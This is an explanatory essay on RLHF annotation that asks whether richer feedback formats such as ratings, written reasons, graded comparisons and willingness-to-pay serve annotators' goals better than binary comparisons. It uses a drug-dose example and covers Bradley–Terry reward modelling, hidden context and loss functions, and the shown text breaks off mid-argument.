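# Whether richer forms of human feedback serve an annotator's goals better than binary comparisons

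## The claim and the terms needed to judge it

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains an AI system on people's judgements of its outputs. Developers use it when they cannot write down in advance what makes an output good, such as what makes a reply helpful or a simulated robot's backflip convincing. The people who judge, mark or correct the outputs are called annotators, and the kind of answer they can give is called the feedback format. The usual format is the binary comparison, in which the annotator sees two outputs and records only which one is better.

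Some researchers think binary comparisons convey too little. In *Reward Learning from Multiple Feedback Types*, Metz, Geiszl and colleagues (2025) write that more diverse feedback "can better support the goals of a human annotator". They give this as a motivation in their abstract, along with the suggestions that different formats might inform one another and that each might have its own biases. Their experiments used simulated feedback, so they did not test whether richer feedback serves human annotators' goals. The claim is plausible, but it needs evidence from other work.

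### From judgements to behaviour

Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes the basic procedure for language models in three steps. Developers start with a model that can already follow a user's questions. They collect people's preferences between its outputs and use them to train a reward model, which gives any output a single number for how good it is. Then they train the first model to write outputs that score well, so what the annotator wanted can affect this training only through that number. Some methods, such as direct preference optimization (DPO), skip the separate reward model and train on the preference pairs directly.

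Comparisons came into this procedure for practical reasons. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) wanted non-experts to be able to teach agents in simulated robotics and Atari games things that people can recognise but cannot necessarily demonstrate. Such agents need hundreds or thousands of hours of experience, and nobody can grade all of it. So they gave contractors a one- or two-sentence description of the task and showed them pairs of clips, each one to two seconds long. The contractors took three to five seconds over the average pair. They could also declare a tie, which counted half for each clip, or say that they could not compare the two, which removed the pair from the data. Christiano and colleagues fitted the reward model on the Bradley–Terry assumption that the chance of choosing a clip depends on the difference in reward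 between the two clips, and kept training the agent while new comparisons came in. Judgements on less than 1% of the agent's interactions were enough to solve complex tasks.

"Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences" reports that, in some domains, people found comparisons easier to give than scores, and that the comparisons were "equally useful for learning human preferences". The claim that richer formats serve annotators better has to account for this finding. However, the finding comes from short clips of movement, and from goals that the experimenters had set and could state in a sentence or two. A written answer can be excellent in one respect and dangerous in another, which is seldom true of a one-second clip of a running robot.

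Developers still use human comparisons in 2026, as one ingredient among many. Lambert and Timbers's *Frontier Post-Training Recipe Survey* (2026) contrasts OpenAI's 2022 InstructGPT, which went from human demonstrations to a reward model trained on human comparisons and then to reinforcement learning, with the 2026 practice of several leading developers, who train a set of specialist models and merge them into one. NVIDIA trained one such specialist, an "alignment teacher" for chat, primarily with RLHF, and *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (2026) mentions newly collected preference data among the training materials. Human choices can also influence a model indirectly. For the model in *Nemotron-Cascade 2* (2026), NVIDIA used two collections that include human preferences, HelpSteer3 and votes from the public comparison site Arena, but a judge model made the pairwise comparisons during training.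 Anthropic's *Training Data Summary* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 lists preference data used during reinforcement learning, a term that covers choices by both people and AI models.

Price explains much of the shift towards AI judges. In the November 2026 edition of his book, Lambert says a single human preference costs about a dollar or more, sometimes over ten dollars, while an AI judgement costs less than a cent. Nobody outside the leading developers knows how they balance human and AI feedback. Lambert reports that these developers still regard human preference data as a competitive advantage, and he expects that AI feedback will never fully replace it.

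### One choice, and what else the annotator might have given

Suppose a user asks a chatbot how much of a medicine to take, and the right dose is 5 mg. Answer A gives that dose in one curt line. Answer B is friendly and clear but tells the user to take 50 mg. The annotator picks A.

An annotator's goal is the system behaviour they are trying to bring about, as distinct from the label recorded in the data. Here the goal is presumably a chatbot that gets doses right and, if possible, is pleasant, while the label is "A". The same annotator could have answered in many other ways.

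| Format | What the annotator gives | In the drug-dose case |
|---|---|---|
| Binary comparison | The better of two outputs | "A" |
| Graded comparison | The better output, and by how much | "A, by a wide margin" |
| Rating | A score for one output | A gets 7 out of 10, B gets 1 |
| Span feedback | A mark on a passage, often with a reason | Underlines "50 mg" in B: "ten times too much" |
| Written reason | A comment on the choice | "B could poison someone. A is right but brusque." |
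| Correction or edit | An improved version of an output | Changes "50 mg" in B to "5 mg" |
| Demonstration | An output of the annotator's own | Writes a friendly answer with the right dose |
| Description | A judgement about a feature of behaviour | "A wrong dose is unacceptable in any tone" |
| Descriptive preference | A ranking of features | "A right dose matters more than a kind tone" |

Metz and colleagues simulate six types of feedback in their 2025 experiments: ratings, comparisons, corrections, demonstrations, descriptions and descriptive preferences. *Mapping out the Space of Human Feedback for Reinforcement Learning* (Metz, Lindner and colleagues, 2024), an earlier framework by an overlapping team, draws on a survey of 141 papers and classifies feedback partly by the person's intent. People who rate or compare are evaluating existing behaviour, while people who correct or demonstrate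 are instructing and must first come up with better behaviour. A description works at the level of features, so it can cover cases that nobody has shown the annotator. In one of the framework's running examples, the owner of a household robot tells it that wooden surfaces of a certain type always need a special cleaner. This instruction covers every such table in the house, whereas a thumbs-down covers only the table the robot has just damaged.

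Annotators can also combine several formats. For *PrivacyAlign* (2026), a dataset for training AI agents to handle private information, annotators chose between two responses and labelled whether each one leaked something sensitive or left out something the task required. They then described any leak or omission in their own words and explained their choice in writing.

### Expressiveness and ease

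The 2024 framework gives some reasons to hesitate before preferring the richer formats in that table. It lists seven qualities of feedback and separates the two that concern the annotator's side, expressiveness and ease. Expressiveness is how well a format lets people communicate what they intend, and ease is how little thought and time an answer takes. A click is easy but conveys little. Writing a full medical answer lets the annotator show exactly what they want, but it takes concentration, some talent for writing, and knowledge of the drug.

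Metz and colleagues also do not claim that expressive formats are always the right ones. They suggest that simple, explicit feedback can suit a closed task with a clear outcome, such as putting dirty dishes in the dishwasher, while an open task such as writing a story calls for more varied feedback. Where a task needs rare expertise, they would let experts instruct and describe, to make use of their knowledge. Where almost anyone can judge the result, low cost and simplicity may matter more. They hypothesize that instructing and describing feel more expressive to the annotator, and expect this to hold above all when the system is still unskilled or the annotator is an expert.

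The proposed measures of expressiveness are also human-centred: how satisfied people say they are, which format they pick when they have several, and how often they add comments or come back. These measure the experience of answering, so an annotator could feel fully heard even if the chatbot still recommended 50 mg.

A feedback format can hold more information and still be less faithful to what the annotator wants. An annotator who does not know the right dose might write three hundred words praising B's warmth. Those words contain far more information than a click on A, but they are a worse guide to what the annotator wants from a medical chatbot, which surely includes safe dosing advice.

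### Whose goal

The claim also assumes that the annotator's goals are the ones that count, which is often untrue in paid annotation work. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (Coyne, 2026) distinguishes three roles that annotators can play (extension, evidence and authority), and "serving the annotator" means something different in each.

In the extension role, the annotator applies the designers' judgement to cases the designers have no time to decide. Coyne reads the InstructGPT project this way. Its researchers wrote that they were aligning the model to their own preferences, and when selecting annotators, they counted it against a candidate who agreed with them less than 75% of the time. The annotator's goal in this role comes from the designers. If the developer's policy were that a chatbot must never state a dose and must send the user to a pharmacist, the annotator ought to reject both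 A and B, whatever they privately thought of them. A forced choice between the two doesn't allow that, and a format that showed the developer how the annotator had applied the policy would be an improvement. Coyne sees no reason why the developer shouldn't overrule the result if they disagree with it.

An annotator may instead supply evidence about something independent of what the designers think, either a fact or a community's standards. Coyne's example of a factual question is whether a medication dosage is correct. A pharmacist who picks answer A gives evidence about the right dose, and designers who ignored that evidence without a good reason would be acting irrationally. The designers need a feedback format that conveys the pharmacist's knowledge without loss or distortion. In this role, an annotator's judgement can also work against the annotator's goal, which here is a chatbot that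 gets doses right. If the pharmacist misremembers and believes that 50 mg is correct, a vivid written reason will carry the mistake into the data more forcefully than a click would, and do more harm to that goal.

When annotators act as an authority, they have a say in what the system does because of who they are, typically members of a randomly chosen group that represents the public. Coyne finds the idea in "jury learning", a method that lets developers set which groups' labels should decide a classifier's output. He recommends authority for politically contested matters, such as whether a chatbot should take a position on who won the 2020 US election. In this role, the annotator's own goal counts for its own sake. A format that only fluent writers can use well would be defective, however much information it recorded, because it would give those writers more than their share of influence.

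The drug-dose case involves two of these roles. The dose is a matter of evidence. Tone, on Coyne's account, is mainly for the developer to decide, perhaps with some evidence about what customers like. A click on A settles both together. Coyne mainly recommends splitting annotation into separate dimensions and choosing annotators, instructions and ways of merging their answers for each. This is a better argument for richer feedback than the appeal to annotators' goals, since it holds even where those goals don't matter in themselves. He concedes that the approach has drawbacks. Several pipelines take more computing power than one, and somebody still has to decide how much a kind tone should count relative to a correct dose.

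Annotators may not know which role they are in. Coyne points out that the InstructGPT instructions asked for helpful, truthful and harmless outputs, but that an annotator could not easily tell whether to apply company policy, community standards or their own judgment. Lambert lists as an open question whether professional annotators follow their instructions or their own values. Until developers know, a format that records intentions more fully may record those of the wrong person.

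### The argument in four premises

Spelled out, the case for richer feedback needs all of the following to be true:

1. A binary comparison drops something that matters to the annotator's goal.
2. The annotator has that something in mind and can express it in the richer format.
3. A learning system can use what the annotator expressed.
4. The behaviour that results from training fits the goal better than behaviour trained on comparisons.

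In the drug-dose case, the label "A" fits the annotator's real reason, but it fits equally well with a preference for short answers or a dislike of friendliness. Other pairs in the data may rule out those readings, for instance a pair of equally friendly answers that differ only in the dose. How much information is lost therefore depends on the whole dataset as well as the single label.

Annotators may not be able to supply the missing information. Someone who chose A because it was quicker to read, for example, has no knowledge about the dose to add. If asked for a reason, they may well come up with one on the spot, and it will look the same in the data as a reason they had when they chose.

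Training may also fail to use the information an annotator supplies. A sentence has to be converted into a training signal, and one simple method that Metz and colleagues mention in the 2024 framework is a sentiment classifier, which turns a remark into minus one, zero or plus one. Reducing "B could poison someone. A is right but brusque" to one of those values loses the information about the dose again. Developers may also collect reasons and deliberately leave them out of training. In *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation* (2026), sixteen annotators compared research reports and had to write one to three sentences on the dominant reason for each choice. The developers trained on the choices and used the reasons only for auditing and quality control. The 2025 experiments of Metz and colleagues bear mainly on whether training can use the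 information, because a simulated annotator takes its answers from a known reward and can always supply them.

The last premise is the one an annotator or a patient would care about, and the other three do not guarantee it. A reward model can predict annotators' comments more accurately and still be a flawed training target. Lambert calls the reward signal "at best a proxy objective", and a system trained hard against a proxy can drift from what the proxy stood for. The direct test would be to compare the finished system's behaviour with what the developers asked annotators to look for. Lambert notes that outsiders cannot run this test on commercial systems because the companies do not disclose that part of the work.

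## What a binary comparison records and what it leaves out

The first premise is that a binary comparison drops something that matters to the annotator's goal. Testing this is easier with one description that fits every feedback format, and *Reward-rational (implicit) choice* (Jeon, Milli and Dragan, 2020) provides one. It treats each piece of feedback as a choice that a person makes from a set of options, aiming for a high reward. The reward is a number that measures how well a behaviour fits what the person wants.

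The choice set is the set of options a person chooses from. In a binary comparison, it is the two outputs on the screen. In a demonstration, nobody lists the options, so the learning system treats the demonstration as a choice from all possible behaviours.

The system also needs a grounding, a rule that translates an answer into the behaviours it stands for. The outputs in a comparison are already behaviours, so they need no translation. Jeon and colleagues ground a sentence such as "Avoid the rug" in all the paths that stay off the rug. When a person can switch a robot off, the choice set is "off" or "do nothing". "Off" stands for whatever the robot did until then followed by standing still, and "do nothing" stands for the robot carrying on. With the choice set and the grounding, the system can treat switching the robot off as a comparison between two behaviours.

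If nobody has written down the options a person chose from, the system may guess them wrongly. For example, a robot told "Do not go into the water" could comply by never moving. It has reason to infer that the person wants something else only if it considers that they could have said "Stay where you are" and didn't.

Finally, Jeon and colleagues need a rule for how people choose. They assume that people tend to pick better options but sometimes slip, and that the probability of choosing an option grows exponentially with its reward:

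P(option) = exp(β × reward of that option) ÷ the sum of exp(β × reward) over the whole choice set

The number β measures how reliably the person picks the best option. When β is zero they choose at random, and when it is large they almost always pick the best. Jeon and colleagues justify the exponential form on the grounds that it assumes only that people's choices fall short of the best option by a certain amount on average.

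### The two-option case

With only two options, A and B, the rule becomes

P(A) = exp(β × r(A)) ÷ (exp(β × r(A)) + exp(β × r(B)))

and dividing the top and bottom by exp(β × r(A)) gives

P(A) = 1 ÷ (1 + exp(−β × (r(A) − r(B))))

This is the Bradley–Terry model, the usual assumption in reward modelling. Developers normally set β to 1. If A and B have equal rewards, the annotator picks A half the time. With β at 1, the annotator picks A 73% of the time if its reward is higher by 1, and 95% of the time if it is higher by 3.

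The formula uses only the difference between the two rewards, so adding 100 to both does not change the result. Pairwise data can therefore identify only reward differences, as Liu, Shi and Sun (2026) point out in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback: A Statistical Perspective*.

Jeon and colleagues illustrate the consequence with a robot that must cross a small grid containing a rug. The reward has three weights: how good or bad it is to go on the rug, to get the rug dirty, and to reach the goal. The person sees one path over the rug and one path around it, and picks the path around. If the person always picks the path with the higher reward, this choice rules out every reward in which going on the rug is good, which is half of the possible rewards. But both paths end at the goal, so the comparison gives the robot no information about whether reaching the goal is better than staying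 at the start.

A demonstration of the same path would rule out more, because its choice set includes paths that never reach the goal. This assumes the person could have shown such a path and decided against it.

Similarly, answers A and B in the drug-dose case are both in English and both address the question, so a click on A doesn't show whether the annotator cares about language or relevance. The answers differ in dose, warmth and length. The click rules out only reward functions that value B's warmth above A's correct dose and brevity combined.

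### How much information a click carries

A label with two possible values carries at most one bit, the information in a fair coin toss. It usually carries less, because annotators make mistakes.

Suppose A's reward is either 1 higher or 1 lower than B's, and the developer considers both equally likely. Under the Bradley–Terry model, the annotator picks the better answer 73% of the time, so after one click the developer can be 73% sure which answer is better. The developer's uncertainty falls from 1 bit to −0.73 × log₂ 0.73 − 0.27 × log₂ 0.27, or about 0.84 bits, so the click supplies about 0.16 bits. If the difference is plus or minus 3, the annotator picks the better answer 95% of the time and the click supplies about 0.72 bits.

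These figures measure information about which answer is better. A clear-cut comparison reveals little about how much better that answer is. Suppose the developer already knows that A is better and wants to know whether the difference is 3 or 6, again with equal odds. The annotator picks A 95% of the time if the difference is 3 and 99.8% of the time if it is 6. Because the developer can predict the choice almost perfectly, it supplies only about 0.02 bits. Liu and colleagues make the same point about designing datasets, where comparisons with nearly certain outcomes add little to the estimate of the reward.

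All this assumes that the annotator notices what matters. Xing (2026), in *Attention-Limited Reward Learning*, drops that assumption and multiplies the reward difference by a factor for how much attention the annotator gives it. A pharmacist sees at once that 50 mg is wrong, while someone else would have to look it up and may not bother. Xing separates comparisons that are "hard because close", where the answers are about equally good, from those that are "hard because hidden", where the difference is large but takes effort to see. Annotators split about evenly in both cases, so a Bradley–Terry reward model will give the two answers similar scores, which would be a serious mistake if one of them recommended a dangerous dose.

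Low attention also greatly reduces the information each click provides. If the attention factor falls from 1 to 0.1, a click on a pair with a difference of plus or minus 1 provides about 0.002 bits instead of 0.16. Xing calculates that to decide which answer is better with at most a 5% chance of error, the developer needs at least 4 labels at full attention, but at least 325 at a tenth of it.

This suggests that richer formats could improve the comparison itself. An annotator who has to mark errors in B may look up the dose, and their choice between the responses would then be better informed even if the developer discarded the marks.

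### What the click on A leaves out

One way to see the losses is to imagine pairs of annotators who have different things in mind and leave the same label.

| What the label leaves out | One annotator who clicks A | Another annotator who clicks A |
|---|---|---|
| Strength | Thinks B could kill someone | Finds A slightly better |
| Reason | Noticed the wrong dose | Likes short answers |
| Place of the fault | Objects only to "50 mg" | Objects to B from start to finish |
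| Acceptability | Would send A to a patient | Thinks both are bad and A is less bad |
| Better answers not shown | Can't think of an improvement on A | Wants A's dose in B's tone |
| Conditions | Would choose A for any user | Would choose A only if the user asked for a dose |
| Doubt | Is certain | Picked at random |

A binary comparison doesn't record whether either answer is acceptable or what a better one would be, because the annotator can only choose between the two shown. If both answers recommended the wrong dose, one 50 mg and the other 500 mg, the annotator would still have to pick one, and training would raise its score relative to the other. The label would be the same as the label for a good answer. The comparison also doesn't record where the fault in an answer is, because the label applies to the whole answer. Training on "A over B" pushes down all of B, including any friendly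 opening, unless other pairs in the data correct for that.

The loss of reasons makes it harder to know what a model would learn from a dataset. *Learning a Canonical Basis of Human Preferences from Binary Ratings* (2025) investigates why people voted as they did on the comparison site Chatbot Arena. The votes came without reasons, so the researchers asked a language model to list preferences that could explain each one. Those preferences may be plausible, but we can't tell from the votes alone whether they match what the voter was thinking.

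*JudgeProfile* (2026), a study of language models that act as judges, distinguishes disagreements that arise because judges perceive the answers differently from those that arise because they have different priorities. The distinction applies to people too. An annotator who picks B may have missed the overdose, or may have seen it and cared more about tone. The first annotator needs a reference book and the second probably shouldn't be judging medical answers, but the dataset records the same "B" for both.

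A change of context can reverse a preference between two answers. *Improving Context-Aware Preference Modeling for Language Models* (2024) presents over 20,000 paired judgements in which the preference depends entirely on the stated context, and each context has a counterpart that reverses it. GPT-4 Turbo generated these data, so they show that such reversals are easy to construct, but they don't measure how often annotators have a particular context in mind.

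In *Internal Pluralism and the Limits of Pairwise Comparisons*, Flanigan and Si (2026) consider people whose goals span many cases, such as wanting a decision rule to treat groups equally or to avoid harming one group disproportionately. What such a goal requires in one case depends on what the rule does in the others. For example, an annotator might want a medical chatbot to warn men and women equally thoroughly, but cannot express that by choosing between two answers to one woman. Flanigan and Si show that comparisons of single cases contain no information about the strongest priorities of this kind.

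### Doubt and disagreement

Flanigan and Si also distinguish two reasons why a person may be unable to choose. They may feel strongly both ways, as when asked whether a runaway trolley should spare their mother or a thousand strangers, or they may not care, as when asked whether it should spare an old sandwich or a plastic bag. If they are forced to choose, their answer looks like a decision in both cases.

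How much does this matter when many people answer? Saravanan, Salla and Kota (2026), in *What Does Disagreement Mean?*, work out what a developer can learn from anonymous forced choices that split 50–50. They describe three situations that would produce this split:

- Everyone is inconsistent, and would give a different answer half the time if asked again.
- Half the annotators firmly prefer A and half firmly prefer B.
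- Nobody has a preference, and the forced choice makes them pick at random.

Developers could average out the inconsistency in the first situation, might give the two groups different answers in the second, and should ask a better question in the third. Saravanan and colleagues prove that developers cannot determine which situation they are in from anonymous binary data, however much they collect.

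Two small changes to binary comparisons can help separate firm preferences from guesses without asking annotators to write or score anything. The first is to show the same annotators the same pair twice. Those with firm views will repeat their answer, while those who are guessing will change it half the time. The second is to let annotators abstain, which identifies those with no preference. The first method assumes that only an annotator's lasting views link their two answers. Annotators who remember their first answer may repeat it to look consistent, and their guesses would then be mistaken for firm views.

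*How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?* (2026) discards ties on purpose, because decisive judgements carry the most information per judgement about which of two models people prefer. That is reasonable if the developer only wants to know the direction of the preference. Flanigan and Si instead want to learn how a person weighs several priorities, and in their simulations the learner often needed considerably fewer questions when people could report that they were undecided. In that setting, an undecided answer shows that the priorities are roughly in balance.

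### Hidden context

Annotators' feedback may also depend on information that the reward model never receives, which Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) call hidden context in *Distributional Preference Learning*. It includes who the annotator was, which instructions they had, and momentary errors of judgement. *Diverging Preferences* (2024) analyses 100 disagreements from each of two datasets by hand and traces them to causes such as ambiguous requests, different tastes in length and layout, and different views on when a chatbot should refuse.

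More data doesn't always average all this out. *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Casper, Davies and colleagues, 2023) gives a small example. An evaluator always judges one type of action, the steady one, to be worth 1. They judge another type, the patchy one, to be worth 10 in 40% of cases, but overlook its value in the other 60% and judge it to be worth 0.

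The patchy action has a mean judged value of 0.4 × 10 + 0.6 × 0 = 4, four times that of the steady one. But the steady action wins whenever the patchy one gets a 0, which happens in 60% of comparisons. A Bradley–Terry model fitted to this win rate gives the steady action a reward higher by ln(0.6 ÷ 0.4), or about 0.41. More comparisons would only make that estimate more precise. Raising the 10 to 1,000 would not change the comparison data.

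Casper and colleagues conclude that comparisons lead to systems with high median performance rather than high average performance. Whether that is bad depends on the annotator's goal. A person who wants good film recommendations might gladly accept six bad films for four wonderful ones, whereas a patient asking about doses would presumably prefer a chatbot whose answers are consistently adequate. A developer who uses binary labels gets the high median by default and may never notice that there was a choice.

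Siththaranjan and colleagues prove a general version of this result. If annotators compare all pairs of options equally often, Bradley–Terry training ranks the options by their Borda count, the average share of comparisons that an option wins against the others. They imagine a chatbot for college applicants, most of whom come from high-income families and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, a US aid programme for low-income students. Information about the grant loses most of its comparisons, so the chatbot learns to leave it out. This happens even though the information matters a great deal to the poorer students and only slightly bothers the rest.

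Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that the order learned from binary comparisons matches the order of average value if hidden context adds independent noise of the same kind to every option. They also show that no method can guarantee this match from comparisons alone when the noise differs between options.

They then tested the effect on real comparisons from an Anthropic dataset. In one half, annotators had chosen the more helpful response, and in the other half the more harmless one. The researchers gave the trained reward models pairs of responses, one safe and one harmful, to "jailbreak" prompts, which try to trick a chatbot into doing something harmful.

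| Reward model trained on | Scored the harmful response higher | Agreed with annotators about helpfulness |
|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness comparisons | 52.4% | 72.6% |
| Harmlessness comparisons | 3.7% | 49.5% |
| Both, mixed together | 25.1% | 68.2% |

The only hidden context in the mixed data is which question the annotator was answering in each comparison. Developers can record that without asking annotators for anything more.

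Even without it, the labels contained information that the standard reward model had missed. The researchers trained a different kind of model on the same mixed comparisons, which gives each response a range of possible scores. When they judged responses by the low end of the range, the share of harmful responses that scored higher fell from 32.1% to 13.4% in one version, with no loss of accuracy on helpfulness. They tested reward models, not finished chatbots, but the result suggests that some of the problems blamed on binary comparisons come from the models fitted to them.

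### What many comparisons can recover

Defenders of binary comparisons can reply that the table of losses describes a single label, while developers train systems on many labels.

The Bradley–Terry model infers how strongly annotators prefer one output to another from how often they pick it. If they pick A over B in a proportion p of judgements, the model estimates that A's reward is higher by the logarithm of the odds, ln(p ÷ (1 − p)), which is about 1 when p is 73%. If they also pick B over C 73% of the time, the two differences add up, so A's reward is about 2 higher than C's. The model then predicts that annotators would pick A over C 88% of the time, even if nobody has compared the two. Developers can estimate every reward difference this way as long as a chain of comparisons links all the outputs.

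Economists have a related result that doesn't depend on the logistic formula. *Preference Identification* (2018) proves that, under fairly general conditions, enough binary choices let an experimenter approximate a person's preferences to any desired accuracy. It also cautions that estimating preferences is not the same as estimating utilities, which measure how much the person values each option.

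Well-chosen pairs can also recover other information that a single comparison leaves out, as with the equally friendly answers that differ only in the dose. A developer can find out whether A is acceptable by comparing it with a reply that sends the user to a pharmacist, and can learn what a preference depends on by keeping the answers and changing the question. Each requires another comparison, and the developer has to think of the right one. An annotator who can write "ten times too much" can report the problem without either. Avoiding this extra work is a stronger reason to use richer formats than the claim that comparisons can't convey such information at all.

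Some losses are also harmless.

Adding a constant to every reward doesn't change which answer is best. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (2022) describes a similar case, in which comparisons of average reward can't show how a random reward varies around its average, but most uses of the reward need only the average. Sun, Shen and Ton (2024), in *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling*, argue that a reward model only has to put outputs in the right order, because it is used to pick out the good ones. Extra detail can even hurt, as in the simulations of *When Less Is More* (2025), where a simple counting method recovered rankings better after the researchers reduced graded comparisons to binary ones.

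### How a reward model fills the gaps

The chain argument depends on many linked comparisons, which developers rarely have. Sun and colleagues contrast reward modelling with Chatbot Arena, where about 130 models had taken part in more than 1.7 million comparisons, an average of over 26,000 each. That is plenty for estimating one score per model. In reward modelling, annotators typically compare each response with only one other, so a thousand responses yield 500 comparisons. Estimating a thousand separate scores would take at least several thousand. The pairs also have no responses in common, so no chain connects them.

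A reward model avoids this problem by computing scores from an embedding, a list of numbers that represents the content of a prompt and response, instead of estimating each score separately. It learns which features of the embedding predict that a response will be preferred. Liu and colleagues describe the simplest version as a logistic regression on the differences between two responses' features. A judgement about one overdose can then affect the scores of other overdoses that no annotator has seen. Sun and colleagues prove that a neural network trained this way can predict preferences accurately with enough data, if the true reward is a smooth enough function of the embedding.

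In the drug-dose case, "5 mg" and "50 mg" differ by one character. If the embedding barely separates them, the reward model can't learn to score them very differently, and it may instead learn to prefer shorter answers.

### When the recovery fails

The estimates also depend on the noise model. Bradley–Terry assumes that a given reward difference produces the same error rate on every pair. If annotators' attention varies across pairs, a 73% win rate could mean a reward difference of 1 that they saw clearly or a difference of 10 that they barely noticed, and Xing proves that comparison data alone can't distinguish the two.

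Uneven attention can cause the wrong answer to be ranked first. In one of Xing's examples, A is the best of three answers, B the second and C the worst. Annotators pick A over B 60% of the time, A over C 60% of the time, and B over C 88% of the time, because the difference between B and C is the easiest to see. The majority picks the better answer in every pair, yet the Bradley–Terry model ranks B first because B has the higher Borda count, winning 64% of its comparisons on average while A wins only 60%.

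Developers can test whether a single reward explains the choices. If it does, the log odds around any loop of comparisons, from A to B to C and back to A, must add up to zero. Xing applied this test to 15,001 decisive votes between 32 models on Chatbot Arena. A single reward could not represent 4.2% of the voting pattern, whereas chance alone would produce 2.5% on average. The excess is statistically significant but small, and pooling votes from different people and prompts could have caused it. On this evidence, a single score per model describes the votes quite well.

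Annotators' choices can pass the test and still produce the wrong reward. If every annotator has the same bias toward concise answers or familiar formats, their choices will fit a single reward perfectly, and that reward will include the bias.

A further problem arises when each pair gets only one judgement, because the chain argument infers strength of preference from how often annotators pick A, and one label gives no frequency. Considered alone, a click on A fits the Bradley–Terry model better the larger the reward difference is, without limit. *Simultaneous Reward Distillation and Preference Learning* (2024) derives the same result for DPO. If one answer always wins, the implied reward difference tends to infinity, however strong the setting meant to keep the model close to its starting point. In real training, limits on the model and its training time keep the difference finite. Its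 size then depends on those limits and on which other pairs the model treats as similar, and hardly at all on how strongly the annotator felt.

More labels per pair would help only where annotators sometimes disagree or make mistakes, because the model estimates the strength of a preference from how often they do. Suppose a hundred careful pharmacists compare the 5 mg answer with one that says 50 mg, and then with one that says 6 mg. If they choose 5 mg every time, the two sets of labels are identical and don't show which error could kill the patient.

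## Ratings and other ways of saying how much better

If the pharmacists had also recorded how much better the 5 mg answer was, the two sets of labels would have differed. Researchers call feedback cardinal if it records how much better one answer is than another, and ordinal if it records only their order. There are several ways to collect cardinal feedback.

With ratings, a pharmacist might give 10 to the 5 mg answer, 9 to the 6 mg answer and 0 to the 50 mg answer. Kharyal, Muslimani and Taylor point out in *Reward Learning through Ranking Mean Squared Error* (2026) that ratings, unlike binary comparisons, also let people report that every answer they saw was bad. But ratings aren't always cardinal. Kharyal and colleagues train simulated robots on labels such as "bad", "neutral" and "good", and use only their order. The step from bad to neutral may be much larger than the step from neutral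 to good.

In *HelpSteer2-Preference* (Wang, Bukharin and colleagues, 2024), annotators could rate either response "slightly better", "better" or "much better" than the other, or choose a seventh option if neither was valid. The researchers left out ties to make annotators look harder for differences.

A slider also lets people show how much they prefer one option, in finer steps. Wilde, Bıyık and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Reward Functions from Scale Feedback*, showed people two robot movements and let them drag a slider towards the one they preferred. *Learning Preferences for Interactive Autonomy* (2022) defines the slider response as a number between −1 and 1. In simulations and two user studies, Wilde and colleagues found that the robot learned more effectively from sliders than from plain choices.

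Whitfill and Slocum (2025), in *Beyond Ordinal Preferences*, ask annotators for their willingness to pay, the most they would spend to get the better response instead of the worse one. They chose money because $5 is worth five times as much as $1, whereas a rating of 5 isn't five times as good as a rating of 1.

Developers can also try to infer how strong a preference is without asking. People tend to answer faster when their preference is strong, but some annotators are faster than others and some texts take longer to read. *ResponseRank* (Kaufmann, Keim and colleagues, 2025) therefore compares response times only within similar groups, such as one annotator's answers, and uses only their order. In tests with artificial data and simulated response times, this method matched an ordinary Bradley–Terry model while using 61–83% as much data.

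### How each answer trains a reward model

Training adjusts a reward model to minimize a penalty called the loss, and the formats differ mainly in this loss. In the table, d is r(A) − r(B), the model's reward for A minus its reward for B, when the annotator prefers A. The function σ(x) = 1 ÷ (1 + exp(−x)) is the logistic function from the Bradley–Terry model.

| Feedback | Loss for one judgement |
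|---|---|
| Binary comparison: "A" | −ln σ(d) |
| Graded comparison with strength m, used as a margin | −ln σ(d − m) |
| Graded comparison with strength m, used as a weight | −m × ln σ(d) |
| Rating: "A gets s" | (r(A) − s)² |
| Willingness to pay: "w to get A instead of B" | (d − w)² |

The loss for a binary comparison is the cross-entropy, which penalises the model for giving a low probability to the annotator's choice. It is 0.69 when d is 0, 0.049 when d is 3 and 0.002 when d is 6. Because the loss keeps falling without reaching zero, a single comparison always favours a larger difference d.

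Training with squared error stops widening the difference in reward between two responses once it matches the amount the annotator gave. If a pharmacist would pay $50 to replace "50 mg" with "5 mg" and 10 cents to replace "6 mg" with "5 mg", the loss is zero when the differences in reward are exactly 50 and 0.1, and it rises if they are larger or smaller.

The two losses for graded comparisons keep the cross-entropy but use the strength of the preference differently. The margin version favours a wider difference between the two responses' scores when the annotator chose "much better". The weighted version, which Wang and colleagues introduced, has the same effect as repeating the pair in the data. The weighting matters when the model can't fit every judgement, because it then gives priority to the strong ones.

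Kharyal and colleagues handle ratings that have only an order by taking one behaviour from each rating class, ranking them with the reward model, and applying squared error to the ranks. This avoids treating the labels as equally spaced.

Wang and colleagues compared several of these losses on the same prompts and responses. Annotators rated each response for qualities such as helpfulness on a five-point scale and then gave a graded comparison. Wang and colleagues tested the resulting reward models on RewardBench, a set of nearly 3,000 pairs in which one response is known to be better.

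| Feedback used | Loss | RewardBench score |
|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness ratings | Squared error | 93.0 |
| Graded comparisons | Cross-entropy, strength as weight | 92.7 |
| Graded comparisons | Cross-entropy, strength as margin | 91.5 |
| The same comparisons, direction only | Cross-entropy | 91.5 |

Adding preference strength to the same comparisons raised the score by 1.2 points with one loss function but did not raise it with the other, so the benefit depends on how developers use the information. RewardBench also measures only whether the model scores the better response higher. A reward model that scored the 50 mg answer only slightly below the 6 mg answer would lose no points.

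The same data show that ratings can lose information that comparisons keep, because a five-point scale is too coarse to record some preferences. When two responses had the same helpfulness rating, annotators still consistently preferred one of them in 45.5% of cases.

### The theorem of Whitfill and Slocum

Whitfill and Slocum give a stronger argument for cardinal feedback than these small gains. They prove that no algorithm that learns only from choices between two responses to the same prompt can always select the best available model, however many choices it is trained on.

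The proof requires only two prompts, one asking for a dose and the other for a birthday poem. Suppose a developer can train only two models. The careful model gives the right dose but writes a clumsy poem, while the charming model writes a lovely poem but gives the wrong dose, 50 mg.

Two customers, a hospital and a greeting-card company, might both prefer the right dose to the wrong one and the lovely poem to the clumsy one. But the hospital would care more about the dose and want the careful model, while the card company would care more about the poem and want the charming one.

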